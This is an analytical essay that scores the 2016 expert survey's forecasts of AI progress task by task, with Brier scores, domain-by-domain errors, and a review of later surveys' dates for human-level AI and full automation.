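Gwern credited almost all of the field's progress to hardware and better use of it. He recalled earlier papers that had the right idea but lacked the data and computing to make it work. He also thought automatic searches for better network designs had been a waste compared with enlarging a standard model. Sutskever's evidence in 2017 included one of these searches, by Google, which can support the general argument for more computing even if it was a poor use of the money.

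### What researchers thought in 2016

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports machine-learning researchers' views on what drives progress in the field. Respondents read that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper in ten years, and estimated how much less progress AI would have made if hardware had become only 5 times cheaper, about half the change on a logarithmic scale. The median answer was 50% less. The median reduction was also 50% for half as much progress in algorithms. It was 40% for half the effort on training data, 40% for half the funding and 30% for half the researchers.

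If computing and algorithms had contributed separately, in the shares calculated above, halving the growth of computing would have reduced progress by about 29%, and halving the growth of algorithms by about 21%. Losses of 50% for each make sense only if computing and algorithms depend on each other, as they did in the transformer. Respondents may also have answered "half" because the questions were about halving. Only 64 people answered the question about hardware and 59 the one about algorithms, and each respondent saw a random three of the five questions. Still, the typical respondent did not rate computing as more important than ideas, even in a year when many of the field's successes came from faster chips.

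### The $10 billion limit

Epoch AI estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $800 million to buy. xAI trained Grok 4 on a cluster, built by March 2025, that cost about $7 billion. In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend around $40 billion on Nvidia chips for a single OpenAI site in Texas. Sutskever's limit was therefore correct if the models of mid-2025 count as AGI. Otherwise, spending has passed the limit without producing AGI, although a site like the one in Texas is also used to run models for customers.

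Developing AI models has become expensive, even excluding the cost of buying chips. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop.

### Abilities that came with size, and those that needed new methods

Some of the abilities on Marcus's list appeared mainly because models got larger. He had made up the word "schmister", meaning a sister between 10 and 21 years old, to show that people could learn a concept from a definition and deep learning could not. Two years later, OpenAI gave GPT-3 a definition of the made-up verb "screeg", to swing a sword at something, and the model used it sensibly in a sentence. Marcus had also written that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning for questions like whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Language models learned to answer such questions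 without being trained specifically for them.

He proposed four challenges for the field, and the first to be met was a school science exam. In 2019 a system from the Allen Institute for AI, built largely on pretrained language models, scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in an exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. Models later learned to answer open questions about videos, and by late 2026 they could play unfamiliar games. His fourth challenge was a robot that could put up a tent or assemble a shelf from the instructions, and robots have not come close to that in published tests.

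Size alone did not produce all of this progress. GPT-3 was poor at following instructions and at long chains of reasoning, and improving these abilities took further training with human preferences or checkable answers. Learning a game quickly also took new methods. EfficientZero, a program from 2021, reached a median score across 26 Atari games slightly above a human tester's after only two hours of practice per game. It did so by learning a model of each game and planning with it, much as Lake and colleagues had recommended, though it remained far behind people at Frostbite.

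Lake and Marco Baroni showed in 2017 that recurrent networks failed badly when they had to combine familiar words in new ways. In 2023 the two researchers trained a small transformer on a long series of little tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing, and it combined new words about as well as people did. A better way of training made this possible without a large network or symbolic components.

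The evidence on whether networks trained to predict learn real models of the world is mixed. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then read the position of the pieces from its internal numbers, and when they changed those numbers, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. Lake and colleagues had asked in 2016 whether a network that predicts bouncing balls would have learned something like Newton's mechanics. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues ran a harder test than Othello, using a network of modest size and the orbits of planets. The network predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to predict forces, the law it had apparently learned was not Newton's, and it differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

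A current language model can do the task from the 1997 experiment, copying odd numbers after seeing only even ones. Its training data includes many discussions of copying, binary numbers and odd numbers, so the case is no longer outside its training. Scaling has resolved most of Marcus's examples in this way, as developers widened the training data until it covered nearly everything people ask about. It is still unclear how far models can go beyond that data, though they have proved new theorems.

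### What Marcus says remains

Marcus does not accept that events have refuted him. In March 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he reviewed his 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall" and marked nearly every claim as still true or still open. He conceded that scaling had "undeniably helped", but not that it had solved any of the problems he had raised. He objected, fairly, that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. But he marked his own claims generously. For example, he wrote that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout, although passengers had been paying for driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022.

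In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which was a harder case for Marcus. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) calls the result amazing but points out that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. The proof also depended on Lean, which is symbolic software, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written in it. Medicine and business have nothing similar, so Marcus doubts that the success will carry over to them, and he compares it to Deep Blue's victory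 at chess.

His point about checking is the strongest of these. AI has advanced most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The objection about human guidance is weaker, since OpenAI's model had disproved the Erdős conjecture on its own six months earlier. The comparison with Deep Blue also seems wrong, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that writes programs and answers letters.

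The Lean proofs combine a neural network with a symbolic system, which is part of what Marcus asked for in 2018. But he had expected the network to handle perception and the symbols to handle inference, whereas in these proofs the network does much of the reasoning and the symbolic program checks it. In December 2025 he was still arguing for more, namely systems in which people program some of the rules of the world into the algorithms (Marketplace, 2025). In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call combining neural and symbolic systems the most promising path to AI that reasons reliably.

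Richard Sutton, whose 2019 essay argued that general methods with more computing eventually beat human knowledge built in by hand, told *Nature* that adding symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". *Scientific American*, which carries his remarks, also quotes Yann LeCun's view that symbolic approaches are "incompatible" with how neural networks learn. So far the record supports Sutton's view of what to put inside the network, but the best systems now routinely use calculators, search engines and proof checkers, which supports Marcus's view that the network should not work alone.

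The criticism that has held up best is that machines need far more experience than people do to learn. A large language model trains on roughly 90,000 times as much text as a person takes in over a lifetime. Developers can accept this because they train a model once and then copy it for millions of users. The inefficiency matters much more when experience is scarce, as it is for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen or an employee learning how a particular office works. By 2025 Sutskever was calling for fundamental research into models that learn as efficiently as people do, which is close to what Lake and colleagues had asked for nine years earlier.

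## The 2016 survey of researchers, scored task by task

Sutskever and Marcus were each arguing for a theory. In 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group of machine-learning researchers and collected forecasts, as dates or probabilities, for 32 tasks. The ten-year forecasts came due in June 2026.

### Who answered, and what they saw

Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, in 2015. Of these, 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so people with strong views about the future of AI had no special reason to answer. The respondents had spent less time in the field than a sample of those who did not reply (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations. These differences probably matter little, because neither seniority nor citations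 predicted when people expected human-level AI.

The tasks ranged from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each researcher saw four, chosen at random, so each task received 24 to 52 answers. Different researchers also got different forms of the question, and some medians probably depend on about a dozen answers.

The small numbers also make it hard to identify good individual forecasters, as Grace and colleagues had hoped to do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a follow-up study that returned to some of the same people, had only two earlier forecasts for laundry and one for composing a hit song.

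### Asking for a date or a probability

The survey asked some respondents how many years it would be until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked others how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both questions, but the two groups' answers often did not match. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent in the first group gave phone banking a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years, while the median answer in the second group was 40%.

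Answers to the probability question implied a lower chance of success by June 2026 than answers to the date question on 22 of the 32 tasks, and a higher chance on only four. Adding up the probabilities for all the tasks gives the expected number of successes by that date, which is about 13 from the probability question and about 18 from the date question. The date question's total uses straight lines drawn between the three dates where necessary.

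Grace and colleagues knew of no clear evidence that either form of the question was more accurate, so they combined the two. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. This method gives 2026 for a high-school essay, while the date question alone gives a median of seven years, or 2023. The dates below come from the date question unless stated otherwise.

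### Feasibility, and one error worked in full

Respondents were to treat a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. This separates what AI can do from what companies find worth doing, but it makes the forecasts harder to score, because a task that no one has publicly achieved may be feasible but untried.

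The race is a good example. The task was to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets with a two-legged robot body, and the median forecast was ten years, or 2026. In Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), a robot from the phone maker Honor covered the course on 19 April in 50 minutes 26 seconds, finding its own way. The human record is about 57 minutes. The robot's average pace was

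3,026 s / 21.1 km ≈ 143 s per km

At that pace, 5 kilometres take just under 12 minutes, and the human road record is 12 minutes 49 seconds. The signed error is therefore

2026 − 2026 = 0

But the winning robot in April 2025 took 2 hours 40 minutes, more than three times as long. A company needed only about a year to get from that time to a record, so the task was arguably already feasible in 2025, which would make the error −1. The errors below are calculated from the dates of public demonstrations, because earlier dates for feasibility are guesses, so many of the true errors may be about a year lower.

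Later results also support the ruling on the race. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that humanoid robots beat the men's records at 100, 400 and 1,500 metres in August 2026. The robot record for the 100 metres was 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58.

### Levermore's score in February 2023

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, made the first full scoring of the survey. He compared the forecasts for the first five and a half years with what AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The extra year gave laboratories time to carry out tasks that had become feasible.

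He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. By his estimate, the forecasts implied about 9. The ten included transcribing speech, answering three kinds of factual question, writing simple Python programs, and playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker.

His Brier score for the median forecasts was 0.21. To get it, he rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the date question. Respondents gave Python a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, for example, so he treated the forecast for five and a half years as 10%. This left 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. The score works out as

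(6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 19 × 0.01) / 32 ≈ 0.21

AI had done six of the tasks given a 10% chance, and each of those has a squared error of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The seven tasks given 50% have a squared error of 0.25 each, whether or not AI had done them. The other 19 have a squared error of 0.01 each. They are 18 tasks given 10% that AI had not done, and poker, given 90%, which it had.

Levermore then checked whether the respondents had been too hopeful or too cautious overall. If every forecast date had been 1.5 times further away, the score would have been 0.27, and if every date had been 1.5 times closer, 0.29. Dates 1.2 times further away or closer would have scored 0.25 and 0.24, respectively. The original dates did better than all of these, which is decent evidence that the respondents had no strong overall bias.

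The score of 0.21 is weaker evidence that the respondents knew which tasks would come first. Someone who knew in hindsight only that 10 of the 32 tasks would happen could have given each a 31% chance and also scored 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69). Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts among the tasks and got 0.31, but he did this only once. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the respondents did know something about the order, although the rounding removed much of the benefit.

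By domain, he found that AI had progressed faster than forecast in generating text and in coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

### The effect of a single ruling

The first published score was 0.19. A corrected copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, with readers' comments, says that Levermore had changed his mind about two tasks. He no longer thought AI had beaten the best StarCraft II players when playing from video, and he now thought AI could explain a machine's choice of moves to a layman.

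The StarCraft ruling made no difference to the score, because its forecast was 50%. The ruling on explanations accounts for the whole change. Moving any task with a 10% forecast from "not done" to "done" adds

(0.81 − 0.01) / 32 = 0.025

The essay was another close call. A history teacher gave a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution 5 marks out of 9, which is a pass but not a high grade, so Levermore ruled the task unmet. He later thought GPT-4 met it. Counting the essay as done would have worsened the score to about 0.24, barely better than forecasting 50% for every task. Success would count against the respondents, even though they expected it fairly soon, because 2023 was their even-chance date and the rounded forecast was only 10%.

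In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander dated each completed task. He reached the opposite verdict on the essay, which he counted as completed in 2023. He was astonished by the 2016 respondents' accuracy until he looked at the repeat survey.

### The same questions in 2022

Grace asked mostly different researchers the same questions in the summer of 2022. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI then completed sooner than the new respondents expected. They had given eight of those tasks less than a 10% chance of being completed so soon. AI had already done some of the tasks before the survey. A program had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, but the median forecast for winning the World Series of Poker was still 2027.

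An odd question may have confused the respondents, but their forecasts were no better for tasks that AI would soon be able to do. ChatGPT came out three months after the 2022 survey closed and, according to Alexander, could do five of the tasks. Respondents had predicted that those five would take between four and ten years.

Between the surveys, the median task's forecast date moved three years later. Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five to ten for a fairly hard task, no matter when they are asked. This fits the evidence well. Such an answer was about right for many language tasks in 2016 but much too long in 2022, so some of the earlier accuracy was probably luck.

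Forecasts for laundry show the same tendency in the opposite direction. The median date was the end of 2021 in the first survey and 2027 in the second. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that used the same test of feasibility, and respondents still gave the task at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

### The tasks in December 2026

The table covers 13 of the tasks and the three specific occupations that are easiest to compare with real products. "At least" means AI had not done the task by the date of the evidence, so the final error must be that large or larger. A question mark means a reasonable person could score the entry differently.

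| Domain | Task | Even-chance date | Best dated evidence | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and code | High-school history essay | 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 0 |
| | Simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | OpenAI's Codex, 2021 | −5 (?) |
| | Translation | 2023 | Level with professionals in some languages, 2024 | +1 (?) |
| | Phone banking | 2022 | A bank reversed job cuts after trying a voice bot, August 2025 | At least +3 (?) |
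| | Bestselling novel or story | 2046 | Unsettled | Not scored |
| Mathematics | Putnam competition | 2051 | DeepSeek, November 2025 | −26 |
| | Publishable theorems | 2066 | Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, May 2026 | −40 (?) |
| Games | StarCraft II from video | 2021 | Not done by early 2023 | At least +2 (?) |
| | Angry Birds | 2020 | Not done by 2023 | At least +3 (?) |
| | An unfamiliar game | 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, November 2026 | 0 (?) |
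| Robots | Folding laundry | 2021 | Good folding at uncertain speed, 2026 | At least +5 (?) |
| | Any LEGO set | 2026 | Not done by 2023 | Probably 0 or more (?) |
| | 5 km race | 2026 | Beijing half-marathon, April 2026 | 0 |
| Occupations | Truck driver | 2026 | Driverless freight on one Texas route, May 2025 | Probably 0 or more (?) |
| | Retail salesperson | 2029 | Not yet due | Not scored |
| | Surgeon | 2046 | Part of an operation on pig organs, July 2025 | Not scored |

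### Language and code

The essay had to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. GPT-4 earned the top grade on the American advanced-placement history exam, which includes essays. In 2016 a plagiarism detector was a program that looked for copied text, though schools now also use software that looks for AI writing. By the 2016 meaning, the forecast was right to the year.

The Python task required a system to write a program for quicksort, a standard sorting method, given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted that way. Codex, a language model trained on public code, could write quicksort easily, but its training data contained many copies. It passes if "only" refers just to what the system is given with the task, but a normal language model can never pass if the word covers training as well. Levermore and Alexander both counted the task as done.

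For translation, AI only had to match a person fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating. Both scorers still judged that it had not met this standard in early 2023. At the main annual translation contest in 2024, judges rated the best systems as good as professional translators in some language pairs. Because the task also covered most popular languages and most types of text, 2024 is a reasonable but uncertain date for when AI met the standard.

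The phone banking task requires AI to match human operators without annoying customers more, and to handle one-off requests such as explaining part of the bank's website. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing a voice bot, then reversed them in August 2025 because it still needed the staff. A leading laboratory might still have succeeded at the task, so even the minimum error of +3 is open to dispute.

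One task was to write a novel "good enough" to reach the New York Times bestseller list. This is almost impossible to score fairly, because a place on the list also depends on fame and marketing, and a human author might hide the use of AI. The forecast date is still 20 years away.

### Mathematics

The forecasts for mathematics were the least accurate. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an annual competition for North American undergraduates. The best student scored 90. The median respondent to the date question had expected a 10% chance of AI matching the best students by 2031 and an even chance by 2051.

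The theorem task was to generate and prove theorems publishable in top journals, "routinely and autonomously". OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture on its own, which meets the standard for quality and autonomy. But the model did not generate the problem, which Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, and one result does not show that it can do this routinely. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even more impressive, but a mathematician guided that work for months.

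If the task is mainly to solve important problems, machines did it 40 years earlier than forecast, an error of −40. If a machine must also pose the problems, the task may still be open, but the forecast has 40 years left to run. Respondents to the probability question gave the task only a 5% chance of being done by 2026, which looks far too low on either reading, given how close the field has come.

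### Games

AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players in 2019, two years before the forecast date. The task was to beat the best players at least half the time, given a video of the screen. AlphaStar does not quite fit because it received data from the game. Levermore counted it at first, and a more generous judge still could, since a large laboratory may have been able to convert video into that data easily.

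The survey's oddest apparent miss is Angry Birds, a game in which players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. The task was to beat the best humans on new levels. Respondents expected this sooner than almost anything else, with a 90% chance within six years, but Alexander found it still undone in 2023. The game has a score and runs on a computer, so it suits reinforcement learning, and the most likely reason for the delay is that laboratories with large budgets weren't interested. If a leading laboratory could have done it within a year, the forecast was right by the survey's own definition.

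The task was to match a human novice at an unfamiliar game, chosen at random and possibly difficult, after less than ten minutes of play. ARC-AGI-3 tests much the same skill, and the leading models were doing well on it by November 2026. Its games are turn-based, though, and simpler than most commercial ones. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave about an 80% chance that AI would play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training, by the end of the year, which suggests how much harder an ordinary game can be. I think the 2016 forecast was about right, but my confidence is low.

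### Robots

Respondents expected robots to fold laundry by the end of 2021 and win a street race in 2026, but the race came first. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) describes laundry as the real test for humanoids. The survey set a demanding standard for it, requiring a robot to fold as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop.

On quality, robots have improved a great deal. In the autumn of 2026 the start-up Sunday put its Memo robot into 20 homes that were new to it. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports that Memo folded 1,860 garments over several weeks and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time, figures that measure its independence rather than its speed.

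The evidence on speed is mixed. The robotics company XYZ cut a robot's clothing-folding time from about 50 seconds to 25, with a 96% success rate, according to Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026). The European's *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours* reports that the DYNA-1 robot worked at 60% of human throughput, by its maker's figures. But 800 napkins a day is one every 108 seconds, which implies that a person needs over a minute for each. That seems slow, so the comparison may overstate the robot's speed relative to a person's.

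In August, other robots still took minutes to fold a single garment and could fail on unfamiliar types, according to 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026). As late as 3 December, DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026) treated folding a single towel as news. None of this shows a robot matching a shop employee across ordinary clothes. Still, the survey allows a well-funded laboratory a further year, and on that basis someone could reasonably call the task feasible now.

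The LEGO task is hard because a robot must be able to build "any" set, and some sets have thousands of pieces. It must work from the instructions, with hardware not designed for the purpose. Both scorers ruled the task unmet in 2023. Robots' poor record at assembling furniture from instructions suggests that June 2026 was too early, but that evidence is indirect.

### Occupations

An occupation counts as automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts warns against comparing forecast dates for occupations directly with those for tasks. The task of "maths research" should be automated earlier than the job of maths researcher, because a job contains many tasks. Respondents also gave later dates when asked about occupations.

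The combined forecasts were 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. The date question alone gave slightly earlier years for all three. A regional breakdown in the first version of the paper puts truck driving 31 to 46 years away and surgery 10 to 20 years away, which contradicts the paper's abstract. The row labels seem to be mixed up, so those figures are best ignored.

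Aurora, an American company, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. A service on one motorway route covers only a small part of the job, which also includes city streets, bad weather and dealing with the load. The forecast date of 2026 was therefore probably too early, though perhaps not by much.

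It is too soon to score the other two. In July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders without human help. The organs were not in living animals, and the procedure is only one stage of one operation. The laundry result is a reason for caution about retail, because folding stock is one of the simpler parts of working in a clothing shop.

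### Average errors by domain

Counting each open task at its minimum error, the averages are:

| Domain | Signed errors counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Language and code | 0, −5, +1, +3 | −0.3 |
| Mathematics | −26, −40 | −33 |
| Games | +2, +3, 0 | At least +1.7 |
| Robots | +5, 0, 0 | At least +1.7 |

These averages point the same way as Levermore's finding, but the lead for language is small. Adding the three question-answering tasks, which Alexander dates to 2022, increases it. Their errors are +1, −4 and −4, and they bring the average for language and code to −1.1. AI did the language tasks roughly when researchers expected, the game and robot tasks somewhat late, and the mathematical tasks decades early. Nobody could have seen the early result for mathematics in February 2023, when both mathematical tasks were still undone.

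Averages in years exaggerate the contrast, because a 50-year forecast can be early by many more years than a five-year one. Proportions of the forecast time are fairer. The Putnam took about a quarter of the forecast time and Python half, while laundry has taken nearly twice as long as forecast, or longer. Mathematics is still the largest miss by this measure, but by a smaller margin.

The result for games could easily change. DeepMind's 2020 program reached human level on all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, six years before the survey's forecast date for outperforming professional testers on "all Atari games". Levermore and Alexander did not count it, perhaps because Atari's console had hundreds of games. Including it at −6 lowers the games average from +1.7 to −0.3. But if AI still hasn't done the StarCraft and Angry Birds tasks in December 2026, their errors will be at least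 +5 and +6, and the average without the Atari task will be at least +3.7.

Laundry is the only task in the robotics average. If it were judged feasible by 2025, the error would be +4 years, which changes little. Theorems affect the mathematics average much more, but without them the Putnam error is still −26 years. The early arrival of mathematics is the only difference between domains that holds under every reasonable judgment of the tasks.

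### A Brier score for June 2026

The probability question allows a cleaner test than Levermore could make, because its ten-year answers need no rounding. Current rulings are possible for 22 of the 32 tasks: the 13 in the table and nine that he had already counted as done. On a strict reading of the tasks, AI had done 14 of the 22 by June 2026. The other eight are theorems, the novel, phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, the unfamiliar game, laundry and LEGO.

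The squared errors for the 22 tasks add up to 6.93, which gives

6.93 / 22 ≈ 0.31

This is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every task. Counting theorems as done would raise the score to 0.36, because the forecast was only 5%. Settling every doubtful case in the respondents' favour, even counting StarCraft, Angry Birds and LEGO as done, would lower the original score only to about 0.25. How Python and translation are judged makes no difference, because both forecasts were exactly 50%.

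Nine of the 22 tasks were included because AI had done them, so the 22 are not a fair sample of all 32. The other ten include composing a hit song and deciphering an unknown language. The strict score for all 32 tasks would be 0.26 if AI had done none of those ten by June 2026, and 0.36 if it had done all of them.

The forecasts look better on the total number of successes. Answers to the probability question implied 13 successes for the full list, and 14 tasks have already been achieved. With some of the remaining ten, the total may be close to the 18 implied by answers to the date question. The respondents predicted fairly well how much AI would achieve in ten years, but were much worse at predicting which tasks it would achieve. They gave Angry Birds a 90% chance and the Putnam 5%, and on the strict rulings those two tasks account for a quarter of the total squared error.

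## Dates given for human-level AI

The 2016 survey also asked when machines would be able to do everything people do. Researchers had been polling one another about such dates since 1972. Most of the dates forecasters gave between 2013 and 2017 are still many years away, but the definitions behind them differ in important ways, some of the answers contradict each other, and several forecasters have since changed their minds.

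### Forecasts before 2012

Some people discount every forecast of human-level AI, saying that researchers have been promising it since the 1950s. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked this claim against histories of the field and many of the original forecasts. He found that expectations peaked between 1956 and 1973. For example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to design better machines would arrive in 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

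In the earliest known poll, from 1972, 59% of 67 British and American computer scientists expected adult human-level intelligence within 50 years, and 27% expected it within 20. The most notorious forecast of the time appeared in *Life* magazine, which quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The quotation may not be accurate, because Minsky denied saying it and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

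The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs. Muehlhauser's collection includes only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The field was therefore clearly too optimistic about human-level AI in only one period, which is a weak reason to assume that forecasts made forty years later also gave dates that were too early.

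### The polls of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom asked about what they called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a machine able to do most jobs no worse than a typical person. They told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers were:

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
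|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Highly cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People who attend AGI conferences are likely to think AGI achievable fairly soon, and they supplied 42% of the replies, which pulled the overall date down to 2040. The other three groups gave dates from 2048 to 2050. The 90% dates also look earlier than they should because they exclude the 16.5% of respondents who answered that HLMI would never be 90% likely.

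### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Bostrom's reliance on these polls in *Superintelligence*. In March 2016 he had one question sent to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, all established researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

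Of the 80 Fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never. Etzioni treated anything over 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and presented the result as a rebuttal of Bostrom.

Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni's survey results agree with Müller and Bostrom's. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had said it would take over 25 years for human-level AI to become even 50% likely, and superintelligence is harder to achieve. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and he complained that Etzioni had misconstrued his answer. Bostrom also thought the polls gave too little probability to late dates.

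Dafoe and Russell are right about the numbers. The answer options in Etzioni's poll also hid a lot of disagreement, since a Fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 and one who saw a 1% chance would probably both have chosen "more than 25 years". In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting a personal attack on Bostrom but still said the poll offered "unique data".

### Two dates for the same event

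Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition in their 2016 survey. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

Other respondents, asked when all occupations would be fully automatable by the same standard, gave a 50% chance of this within 122 years, or by 2138.

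These dates are in the wrong order. A job is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job. Full automation must therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, t:

P(full automation by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The unprocessed answers collected by AI Impacts are very inconsistent. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a median 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, but gave full automation only a 0.01% chance. They also expected machines to be able to do every task in 40 years, but expected them to take 50 years to be able to do an AI researcher's job.

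Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted himself. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. The questions also differed in two other ways. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed, and the full-automation question followed several about particular jobs, including one about an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about surgeons and AI researchers may well have reminded people how much work machines would have to master.

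Still, a settled opinion should not move by 77 years because of a few preceding questions. Alexander compares the result to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". He argues that people without a firm view make one up when asked, so small changes in wording have large effects. Many of the respondents worked on computer vision or robot arms and may never have considered the date of human-level AI.

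Forecasts also differed widely by where respondents had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with undergraduate degrees from North America expected it in 74. Even so, more than half of respondents believed they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher. The figure of 45 years is best read as one of several results that surveys of the field would have produced in 2016, depending on who replied and how the question was worded.

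### The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023

Researchers repeated the question three times over the next seven years.

| Survey | What machines must do | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | About 27 | – |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 | 41 | – |
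| 2022 | As in 2016 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* gives a date of 2060 for the 2019 survey, against 2058 for the 2016 answers when processed in the same way, even though the 2019 definition is weaker and should have produced a much earlier date. People who had replied in 2016 were also asked about the original definition again. Among the 49 whose answers could be matched, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, although a change that size could be chance in so small a group.

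By then OpenAI had released GPT-2, and programs had beaten top players at Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Respondents did react to progress on particular tasks. Their date for AI writing a bestselling novel, for instance, moved from 2059 to 2034. But they apparently did not connect this 25-year change with their date for AI doing nearly everything.

GPT-3 followed in 2020. In April 2022 Google published PaLM, a larger language model, and performance was still improving with scale as the scaling laws predicted. The forecast for human-level AI in that summer's survey was still 2060.

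ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models surprised most experts in those two years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the forecast date for HLMI was 13 years earlier than a year before, and the date for full automation was 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey covered twice as many conferences and paid participants, so a change in who answered may explain some of the difference. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that Etzioni polled, declined to take part because of how the survey framed its questions about risk.

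The dates forecast for full automation are harder to explain, though much of their movement is probably noise. Between 2016 and 2022, while AI improved quickly, the forecast date moved later by 26 years, and over the next year it moved 48 years earlier.

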